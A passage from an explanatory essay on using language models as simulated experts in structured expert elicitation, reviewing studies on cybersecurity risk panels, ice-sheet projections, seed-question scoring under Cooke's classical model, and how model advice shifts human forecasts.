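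Still, this is an easier task than most expert panels face. Someone estimating how often a reactor pipe breaks doesn't have a table of 19 similar pipes with known break rates. The largest errors on CyberGym came where the hidden agent was better than every visible one, so the panel had to estimate a score higher than any in the table. The test also used only one round and no mediator, so it shows that simulated experts can estimate a missing value in a table, but not that the Delphi procedure helps them do it.

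The simulated experts' ranges were much worse than their best estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. Human experts are overconfident too, but a risk model needs a measure of how wrong an estimate could be, and these ranges don't provide one.

### Malware: agreeing with one side

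The quantities people most want a panel to estimate have no known value, so Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. Comparing the results requires each expert's estimates, which few studies publish. Two of the three studies concern cybersecurity, and Fritz co-authored one of them.

In the smaller one, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help, starting from a 25 percent chance without AI. The experts considered five hacking puzzles from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest the AI could solve. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion.

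The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were tidy, isolated problems and that real malware development is messy. GPT-5.1's simulated panel was within 5.0 points of Group A on average, while Claude Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points away and generally higher.

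Lorenz and Fritz note that GPT-5.1 was closer to Group A than the two human groups were to each other. Their figures also imply that it was at least 11.6 points from Group B. The simulated panel's answers were therefore on one side of a dispute that the experts had not settled, and nobody knows which side is right. The human averages also come from very few people, with only three in Group A and two in Group B on the third puzzle.

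That puzzle produced the largest gap between people and models. The human groups gave 39 and 30 percent, while the simulated groups gave between 51 and 61 percent. Some human experts suspected the puzzle had taken human teams a long time because it was tedious, and one thought it called for less creativity than a puzzle rated easier. Lorenz and Fritz suggest this may explain the gap. If so, the human experts showed the kind of judgment organizers want by discounting a misleading difficulty rating, which the simulated experts failed to do.

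### Ransomware: close on probabilities, far apart on counts

The larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), used IDEA. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated how AI would change ten quantities in a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, such as the number of attackers, the chance of getting through each stage and the damage. They did this for five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. Superforecasters ran the discussion between rounds.

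The team could not repeat this much work for the other eight scenarios it wanted to model, so it created five personas, ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used their estimates instead. One human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. Lorenz and Fritz later adapted the same personas.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues ran panels of human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply in the risk model, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times larger than that from the simulated experts'.

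Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with their own two models and found the same split between probabilities and counts. The table gives the panels' median final-round estimates for the most capable AI considered.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

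Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were well below the human experts', while Claude Opus 4.1's were far above them for both counts in the table. An organizer therefore can't apply a standard correction, because even the direction of the difference depends on the model. Reading the rationales wouldn't help much either. Those from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both included limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates were 27 and 175 attackers, respectively.

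The close agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it appears. All the panelists, human and simulated, saw the same estimates for a world without AI, and a probability can't go above 100 percent. A panelist who only repeated those estimates, like the ForecastBench entries that copy the market price, might also have come fairly close. Scoring such a panelist alongside the others would be a useful check.

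Overly narrow ranges can distort the final result even if the best guesses are sound. For several of the scenarios that relied on simulated experts, the risk model implied that current AI reduces some part of the risk, and for espionage by the most capable attackers, it implied that AI reduces the total risk. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that today's tools would hinder a skilled attacker, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues also attribute it to the shape of the ranges. The starting estimates often had a long tail of very large values, which raises the average. The simulated experts tended to return narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where they predicted almost no change. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

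The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, although the prompt specified that it could do everything the less capable one could. Human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure for the effect of AI that was a third of it.

### The ransom question

One of the ten quantities shows how a simulated panel can go wrong without anyone noticing. The experts' worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30 percent. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. Someone could therefore start from $550,000, or from $165,000 after multiplying by 0.30 to include the victims who pay nothing.

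The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, so the two simulated panels' estimates were far below the human ones. The literal wording arguably supports the simulated experts' starting point. But Lorenz and Fritz treat the amount among victims who pay as the intended quantity, which would mean most of the simulated experts misunderstood the question.

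The discussion round made the estimates worse on one panel. Only one Claude Opus 4.1 persona had started from the intended figure, and it estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. The mediator's summary gave the minimum, mean and maximum, and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. The facilitator in the water utility example asked what could explain Dogwood's outlying estimate, but this mediator didn't ask for an explanation. The Claude persona described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others were mixing up the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

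Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' intermediate reasoning, where the multiplication by 30 percent appears. It was absent from Claude Opus 4.1's written rationales, so an organizer who read only those would have missed it.

They then repeated the question, stating explicitly that the ransom was conditional on payment. Every simulated expert now started within 6 percent of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6 percent of the human median at all five levels of AI capability. Claude Opus 4.1's panel started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that figure for the most capable AI, similar to its overshoot on the counts.

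The rerun shows that most of the gap came from the question rather than different beliefs about ransomware. However, Lorenz and Fritz knew the human answers when they looked for a problem. An organizer with only a simulated panel would have seen eight of ten panelists, across two base models, roughly agree and would have had little reason to investigate.

### Ice sheets: a different field

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method outside cybersecurity, using *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, by Bamber and colleagues (2019). In that study, 22 ice experts used Cooke's classical model to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz wrote new personas, such as a Greenland glacier specialist and an ice-sheet modeler, and compared their answers with the 14 usable sets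 of human answers, weighting all experts equally.

For 2050, the nearest date in the study, both models' medians under high warming were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300 under high warming, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human median, while Claude Opus 4.1's was nearly as high as the human median, so the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz describe the general pattern as close agreement at near dates and divergence at distant ones, but the roughly twofold gap in 2050 is not close agreement.

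Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether they could update a finished study with new evidence. When they added ice sheet measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 percent. A human panel would have had to meet again to make this update. It's less clear whether the medians fell by the right amount. The new measurements covered two to five years, and each ice sheet's contribution was within 0.2 millimeters of the earlier trend. Yet the median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters, even further from the human estimate. Lorenz and Fritz don't say how large the change should have been.

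### Five personas are not five experts

In the ransomware study, personas did little to reproduce the variety that a human panel gets from its members' different careers. Before any feedback, estimates from different personas on the same base model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same persona on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between base models was still 4.4.

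Changing the personas also had little effect on the panel's final estimates. For the malware study, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters. The estimates moved by 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Claude Opus 4.1, far less than the 16.6-point difference between the two human groups.

The personas did affect the written rationales. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1's simulated experts mentioned their role or background in about 19 percent of their rationales and Claude Opus 4.1's in 10 percent, while the human experts never did. The simulated experts also cited the panel's average or feedback in roughly half of their rationales. The human experts did so in fewer than 1 percent of theirs, although their estimates also moved toward the group average.

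An organizer who sees five simulated experts agree after two rounds has therefore learned very little. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round estimates and from the disagreement between base models. The benefit of later rounds is also unclear. In early experiments, Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that a second round didn't significantly change the quality of the simulated experts' estimates, so they used only one round. Human panels usually improve between rounds because members know different things, whereas five copies of one model with the same briefing have much less information to exchange.

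Another choice is whether a simulated expert should remember its earlier answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the 2025 companion to the ransomware study, keeps the same experts for every quantity in a risk model because estimating one quantity helps with the others. Lorenz and Fritz copied this by letting each simulated expert keep its conversation history. The estimates should then be more consistent with one another, but an early misreading can carry over to later answers. Organizers can run a simulated expert both with and without its history, which they can't do with a person.

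### Models on SHELF questions

Most of these experiments use Delphi or IDEA, but models have also made the individual judgments used in SHELF. In a small trial in summer 2025, ten models estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and how far cleaner air would reduce deaths in the United Kingdom. The instructions restricted them to a dossier of evidence, and each model answered each question five times.

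All ten models gave coherent first judgments, and their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 meters. When asked to check their answers, though, about half occasionally changed a number in a way that contradicted their own reasoning, so an organizer should compare the answers from before and after the check. The trial didn't include a human panel answering the same questions.

*Crafting future scenarios with the help of AI* (Mueller and colleagues, 2024) used an early hybrid panel to compare human and model ratings of future scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz summarize the result as a moderate correlation, with the model's ratings leaning positive. Models have changed so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

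### Judging research proposals

Simulated experts do much worse at predicting judgments that nobody has written down. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, based on questions drawn from real proposals. They then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

The researchers whose judgments set the human standard at first agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Each then discussed the disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after this discussion, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

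The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, only just above what luck could produce with so few pairs. No other model was clearly better than chance, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, so newer models don't seem to be automatically better at predicting experts' preferences. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. Example judgments from the researchers helped some models and not others, and Baig and colleagues found that models often turned the examples into crude rules about which techniques a researcher likes.

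TASTE is limited as evidence about expert panels because its answers are preferences rather than facts, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be the better judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that this is less likely. It compares more than 90,000 model-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from models, rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. An organizer who judges a simulated expert by how professional its rationale sounds could therefore be misled.

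### Knowledge, recall or shared error?

A simulated panel may agree with a human one because it draws on knowledge of the subject, because it repeats what experts have already published, or because it makes the same mistake as the experts.

The highest agreement rate in this literature may reflect recall of training data. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, combined a small panel of senior experts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first phase, the model reproduced 95 percent of the conclusions in published expert consensus, but it could have learned those conclusions, or the studies behind them, during training. In the second phase, it agreed with the senior experts on the direction of the answer 95 percent of the time, but its answers lacked the nuance that comes from practical experience. Agreeing on direction is also much easier than agreeing on a number.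 The model may still be useful for summarizing the literature, but a panel can get a summary from its evidence dossier, and it brings in experts for what the dossier leaves out.

The other results are harder to explain by recall. Both cybersecurity studies came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so neither model could have memorized the human answers. The ice-sheet study had been public for years by then, but the models missed its human median by half, so they were not copying it, though they may have relied on other published projections.

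The missing-score test provides the best evidence of knowledge, because the answers are known and memory explains little of the accuracy. But it shows only that the models know enough about a set of AI systems to place one among the others. Their estimates became less reliable when they had to go beyond the known cases, as with the best agent on CyberGym, the number of ransomware attackers and the ice in 2300. Human experts also disagree more at such extremes, but people often convene panels to answer these questions.

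Shared error is the hardest to rule out. Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group succeeds with an AI model's help, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that all their experts might be far from the true value. Models learn from the reports and papers that experts read and write, so a mistake common in a field could easily appear on both panels. In forecasting, for example, human forecasters and top AI systems both underestimated AI progress. A study that scored the systems on their agreement with the forecasters would have rated them highly.

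Disagreement between human and simulated panels can be more useful than agreement, because it gives the organizer something to look into. The ransom question had two possible readings, and nobody would have looked for them if the two panels had given similar numbers. In the malware study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had to discard two human experts' answers after learning that the experts had misinterpreted the question. Testing the questions on a few simulated experts would cost a few dollars and might catch some of these ambiguities before they take up real experts' time.

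## How much weight should a model's estimate get?

A language model's estimate should get as much weight as its record on similar questions justifies. Cooke's classical model turns such a record into a weight by simple arithmetic, but it is harder to find seed questions whose answers the language model hasn't already seen. Without them, it is safest to publish the language model's estimate next to the panel's and keep it out of the average.

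### From 20 seed questions to a weight

A panelist's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values of a quantity into four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. For 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst counts where the true values actually fell and computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of bin i and sᵢ is the observed share. A perfect match gives zero. As Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, the calibration score is the p-value of this result: the probability that a perfectly calibrated panelist would do at least this badly by luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

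Suppose a hydrologist's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, so 10 percent of the true values fall below her ranges and 10 percent above. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four add up to 0.044, and multiplying by 2N = 40 gives 1.78. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance 62 percent of the time, so her score is 0.62. For a model that misses twice as often, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, the same calculation gives 12.4 and a score of 0.006, about a hundredth of hers.

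The information score measures how concentrated a panelist's estimates are compared with a flat distribution over the plausible range. If a quantity could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The score doesn't depend on the true value, so any panelist can raise it by giving narrower ranges. Suppose the hydrologist's average score is 0.55 and the model's is 1.15.

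| Panelist | True values per bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 98% |
| Model | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 2% |

With equal weights, the model would have counted for half. Its narrower ranges doubled its information score, but that barely helped. This is typical because, according to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

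The model might lose even its 2 percent, because the analyst also gives no weight to panelists whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens compiled, a single expert got all the weight.

The simulated experts in *Scalable Delphi* gave ranges that contained 39 to 80 percent of the true values, so they could score well or very badly on this measure. If we treat their ranges as 5th to 95th percentile intervals and split the misses evenly between too high and too low, an expert whose ranges contain the true value on 80 percent of 20 questions scores 0.62, while one at 40 percent scores about 0.000001.

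The calibration score depends only on which bin the true value falls in, so a model with excellent best guesses but overly narrow ranges can lose nearly all its weight. In a study of Dutch office rents, the equal-weight combination scored 0.06 on calibration and the performance-weighted one scored 0.33, but the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the actual rents. An organizer who needs only a central estimate may therefore lose useful information by weighting on calibration.

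The score also depends on how many questions a panelist answers, and a model can easily answer hundreds. A panelist with the hydrologist's proportions over 200 questions would score 0.0005 instead of 0.62, because a well-calibrated panelist is much less likely to get those proportions by chance over that many questions. Cooke and Goossens generally score everyone as if they had answered only as many questions as the panelist who answered the fewest. An organizer should do the same for a model.

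### Weighting a panel of models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried seed-based weights on panels made up only of models. They used multiple-choice questions from two public benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and set aside a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so a model averaging 0.8 gets twice the weight of one averaging 0.4. This formula penalizes weaker models far less than Cooke's p-value does.

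The weighting hardly mattered with three strong models. With seven models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 83.8 percent under equal weights to 87.8 percent, just below the best single model's 88.0 percent. On MMLU, the weighted panel beat the best model by less than a percentage point. The weighting helped most against bad panelists. When Zheng and Zhang added artificial panelists that were confidently wrong about economics, the panel answered 67 percent of questions on that subject correctly with equal weights and 89 percent with subject-specific weights.

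They also varied the number of seed questions. With five per subject, giving each model a single weight across all subjects worked better than weighting it separately by subject, but with fifty, separate weights worked better. Most of the 33 expert panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed had only ten seed questions, which is probably too few to judge a model topic by topic.

Both benchmarks have been public for years, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the target questions came from the same benchmarks. A model that had memorized the answers would do well on the seeds, receive a large weight, and then do well on the targets too. On a real panel, it would receive a large weight for its memorized seed answers but might estimate the targets poorly.

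### Seed questions a model hasn't seen

Colson and Cooke recommend drawing seed questions for human experts from forthcoming reports, unpublished data, or new combinations and subgroups of existing data. New combinations are less suitable for a model that can search the web and run code, because it may calculate the answer from the published figures. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work for people because experts do no better on them than anyone else, and for a model they mostly test memory.

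*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several less obvious ways for answers to leak. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model as guidance for users, but don't guarantee that its training data stops there. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt put its cutoff at November, it gave the correct date of their November meeting. The date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

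Restricting a search engine to older pages is also unreliable. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, probably because the engine's ranking reflected the events of January 6, 2021. A page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

Careful filtering can keep this kind of leakage small. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The paper estimates that 1.65 percent of the system's search results revealed information from after the forecast date. Removing every suspicious response changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

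Turning search off would stop these leaks, but it would also change what the organizer is testing. On 64 questions from live prediction markets, the Bridgewater system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, much worse than answering 50 percent every time. If a model will search when it answers the target questions, a weight based on its answers without search is a poor guide to how accurate it will be.

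Even the choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a researcher used the question to test a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset and 10 percent in another had this flaw.

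Human forecasts can also leak to the model. An earlier panel's estimates of the same quantities may be in the training data or turn up in a search, and a model that repeats them adds no new information. Averaging its estimate with the current panel's then gives weight to the earlier experts' judgments as if they were the model's own. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the human forecasts openly and measuring how much it improves on them.

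The best remedy is to use seed questions that nobody can answer until after the panel has finished, as in the Great Lakes study. If that takes too long, the organizer can use events from after the model's release. The release date is a firmer limit than the stated cutoff, which needs a buffer of a few months. With either kind of question, the organizer must have been able to confirm any of the possible answers by the test date. These precautions take time, and a model's skill on questions that resolve within weeks may reveal little about its skill on a thirty-year question.

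Fresh questions can also be too similar. The easiest way to write 20 is to ask for the same figure in 20 regions from one upcoming statistical release, but a single surprise could then push many of the answers the same way. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three studies with related questions. Their 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example above carried only as much information as 11 independent ones, the model's calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.08.

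Calleo's estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the questions are related. For the study of oil markets and economic growth, the 20 questions could be worth anywhere from 8 to 14 independent ones. In the simulations, weights based on corrected scores forecast new quantities about as well as the usual weights or slightly worse. An organizer would do better to draw the seed questions from several unrelated sources.

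In these simulations, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights, while weights with an optimized cut-off reduced it little or not at all. This suggests keeping a poorly scoring model in the average, with its tiny weight, though results from simulated panelists may not carry over to real ones.

### Combining estimates without seed questions

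When there are no usable seeds, organizers usually fall back on equal weights. A model's influence then depends on how many times the organizer puts it on the panel. In the water utility example, the five panelists' final best guesses averaged 38 failed pumps. Adding a model that guesses 60 raises the average to 42. Adding the same model as five personas, each guessing 60, raises it to 49 instead. Since personas on one base model share most of its errors, it is hard to justify giving a base model more than one vote.

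The model's vote should be an average of several runs. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of their system improved its Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and that taking the median worked about equally well.

A model can improve the combined forecast even if it is less accurate than the people. Suppose the model gets weight w and the people get 1 − w. The Brier score of the combination is

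w²M + (1 − w)²H + 2w(1 − w)C,

where M and H are the model's and the people's own Brier scores, and C is the average product of their errors. If the two always make the same errors, C is as large as M and H, and combining them achieves nothing. The less their errors coincide, the smaller C is and the better the combination.

Alur and colleagues tested a combination of their system's forecasts and a prediction market's on 322 questions, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market's Brier score was 0.111 and the system's was 0.126. The best-fitting combination put about a third of the weight on the system and scored 0.106, better than either alone. These figures imply that C, the average product of the two forecasts' errors, was about 0.096. A plain average would therefore have scored about 0.107, achieving most of the gain without fitting any weights.

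Combining the system's forecasts with the market's didn't help on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The system scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 when combined with the market (lower is better). It had probably already used the market price, since it scored 0.085 without it.

Both tests used past yes-or-no questions and human forecasts from large crowds on prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The gain might be larger or smaller for a panel of engineers estimating pump failures. Even in the larger test, the 95 percent interval for the system's ideal weight ran from 12 to 47 percent.

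Another option is to show the model the human forecast and let it combine the two. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and asked them to revise their own. The models became 17 to 28 percent more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Those models are out of date, but Alur and colleagues found a similar problem with newer ones. A model that read ten forecasts and produced a final one did worse than their plain average because it gave outliers too much weight. It beat the average only when it could search for evidence on the points where the forecasts disagreed.

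The analyst can also adjust a model's probabilities before combining them. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, giving perhaps 60 percent when 85 would be right. They corrected this by multiplying the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √3, which turns 60 percent into 67 and 85 percent into 95. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The simulated experts in *Scalable Delphi*, however, gave ranges that were too narrow. A model may therefore be underconfident about yes-or-no events and overconfident about quantities, so an adjustment that improves one kind of estimate could make the other worse.

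### Who answers for the number?

Cooke and Goossens set four conditions for treating expert judgments as scientific data: accountability, empirical control, neutrality and fairness. They had human experts in mind, and some of the conditions are awkward to apply to a model.

Accountability means reviewers can see all the data and reproduce the result. Part of this is easier with a model, because the organizers can publish the exact prompt, every run and every search result. But reviewers can't rerun a model once its developer has changed or withdrawn it, so models with downloadable weights have an advantage.

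Cooke's studies also publish the experts' names and qualifications, though not who gave which estimate. A named expert has a reputation to protect and can explain or correct an estimate. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* includes showing experts their assessments, their weights and the passages of the final report that name them. None of this works with a model, whose written rationale may even omit the step that determined the answer, as happened with the multiplication by 30 percent in the ransom question.

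One of the organizers should put their name to the model's estimate and be ready to defend or withdraw it, because the organizers chose the model, wrote the prompt and decided to use the output. The model's developer never saw the question, so can't reasonably answer for the estimate.

Neutrality means the method encourages experts to give their true opinions. Cooke's scoring does this for people because, over many questions, honest percentiles earn the highest expected weight. With a model, the relevant incentives are those of the person setting it up, who could keep changing the prompt until the answer looks right. To prevent this, the organizers should fix the model, the prompt and the number of runs before anyone sees an estimate of the target quantities.

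Picking the setup that does best on the seed questions is also risky. Someone who tries 30 setups on 20 questions and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck, and should test it on new questions before giving it a weight. Conflicts of interest can also arise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues used an Anthropic model to estimate the risks of AI misuse, and a human panelist employed by Anthropic would have had to declare an interest.

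Fairness means not judging panelists before they have been tested. Organizers who follow this rule can't exclude a model just because it is a model, or promise it a fixed quarter of the weight. They also can't use seed questions that the model has memorized, because that would be unfair to the people on the panel.

Empirical control means checking estimates against reality, which is what the seed questions are for. If an organizer can't find suitable seeds, Cooke and Goossens recommend settling for a different goal, such as a census, which describes the range of views in an expert community, or a political consensus, which gives weight to each group with a stake in the decision. There is no obvious reason to give an untested model weight in either, since it isn't a member of the community and doesn't represent a stakeholder.

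### Listing the model's estimate separately

Publishing the model's estimate separately lets readers decide how much to trust it. If they see 38 from the panel and 60 from the model, they can weight the two as they like. If they see only the average of 42, they can't tell that the model disagreed or that a single entry moved the result by four pumps. The disagreement may also be worth investigating, as it was with the ransom question.

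Leaving the model's estimate out of the average can make the average less accurate. In the Bridgewater test, leaving out the system would have worsened the Brier score from 0.106 to 0.111. Readers who have to combine the numbers themselves may also do it badly.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the panel's estimate, the model's estimate and a combination whose weights the organizers fixed in advance. This takes little extra work, because analysts using Cooke's method already recalculate the result with each expert left out. The panel's estimate should be the main result until the model has been tested on fresh seed questions from the same field.

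The water utility will know within a year how many pumps failed, and can use that number to judge the model before the next panel. An estimate for a reactor pipe that might break once in 100,000 years can't be checked this way, so the case for adding the model's estimate to the average has to rest entirely on how well the model does on other questions.

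## What happens to people's estimates when a model advises them?

People who see a language model's estimate usually move part of the way toward it. If the model is the better forecaster, they become more accurate but tend to stay less accurate than the model. Most of the forecasting evidence comes from paid online participants, students and volunteers, and no experiment seems to have measured the effect on a real expert panel.

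Organizers also lose control over the model's weight when it advises panelists. They can fix its share of the average in advance, but each panelist who sees its estimate before finalizing their own decides privately how much to adjust toward it.

### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure influence by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. In the water utility example, Ash first guessed that 30 pumps would fail. If a model then suggested 70 and Ash settled on 50, the weight would be (50 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the model suggested 31 and Ash went to 32, the weight would be 2, although Ash would have barely moved.

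How far Ash should move toward the model's estimate depends on how accurate each of them is. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a standard model in which the person's own estimate and the advice each equal the true value plus random error. If the two errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is r/(1 + r), where r is the variance of the person's errors divided by the variance of the advisor's. Ash should therefore move 50 percent of the way if the two are equally accurate (r = 1), 80 percent if the model's typical error is half of Ash's (r = 4), and 20 percent if the model's typical error is twice Ash's (r = 0.25).

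So moving a long way toward a better forecaster's estimate isn't a bias in itself. It is anchoring if Ash would move just as far toward a bad number, such as one from a roulette wheel. Researchers can't distinguish the two if they show people only good advice. If Ash has no way to recognize a bad number, the fault lies mostly with whoever supplied it.

### A good assistant and a biased one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, deliberately varied the quality of the advice. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant. Each participant forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, with a chatbot open in another window that they could use as much as they liked after a first message.

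Two of the three groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available. For one group, the model was prompted to work like a superforecaster by starting from how similar cases turned out, adjusting for the specifics, weighing the evidence on both sides and giving a range. For the other, it was prompted to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such things usually happen). The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model that was instructed not to forecast.

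The table shows each assistant's error when the researchers asked it the bare question, followed by the average error of the people in each group. The researchers trimmed extreme errors, then divided the rest by the spread of the control group's errors to put all six questions on one scale.

| Quantity, December 2023 | Superforecasting assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | Control group | Superforecasting group | Biased group |
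|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% low | 13% high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% high | 471% high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% low | 57% high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% low | 46% high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% low | 322% high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | 15% low | 70% high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
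| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The average error was 24 percent lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28 percent lower with the biased one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

The bitcoin question distorts these averages. It asked for the hash rate, which is the bitcoin network's computing power, but some participants apparently gave the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The biased assistant's users were less likely to do so, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher and closer to the truth. Without this question, the reductions were 41 percent for the superforecasting assistant and 29 percent for the biased one. This is the expected order, but the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results, so a new trial is needed to confirm it.

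### Why would bad advice help?

Part of the puzzle remains even without the bitcoin question. On the Dow Jones average and the number of flights, the biased assistant's forecast was much further off than the other assistant's, yet its users ended up with more accurate estimates.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking with a capable model that is willing to discuss numbers made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that many participants had little idea of the right order of magnitude. A forecast that is 46 percent too high is still a big help to someone who would otherwise be off by a factor of ten. The table partly fits this explanation. The biased assistant's users did barely better than the control group on migrant arrivals, where its forecast was almost six times the true figure. But they still gained on AI papers, where its forecast was more than four times too high.

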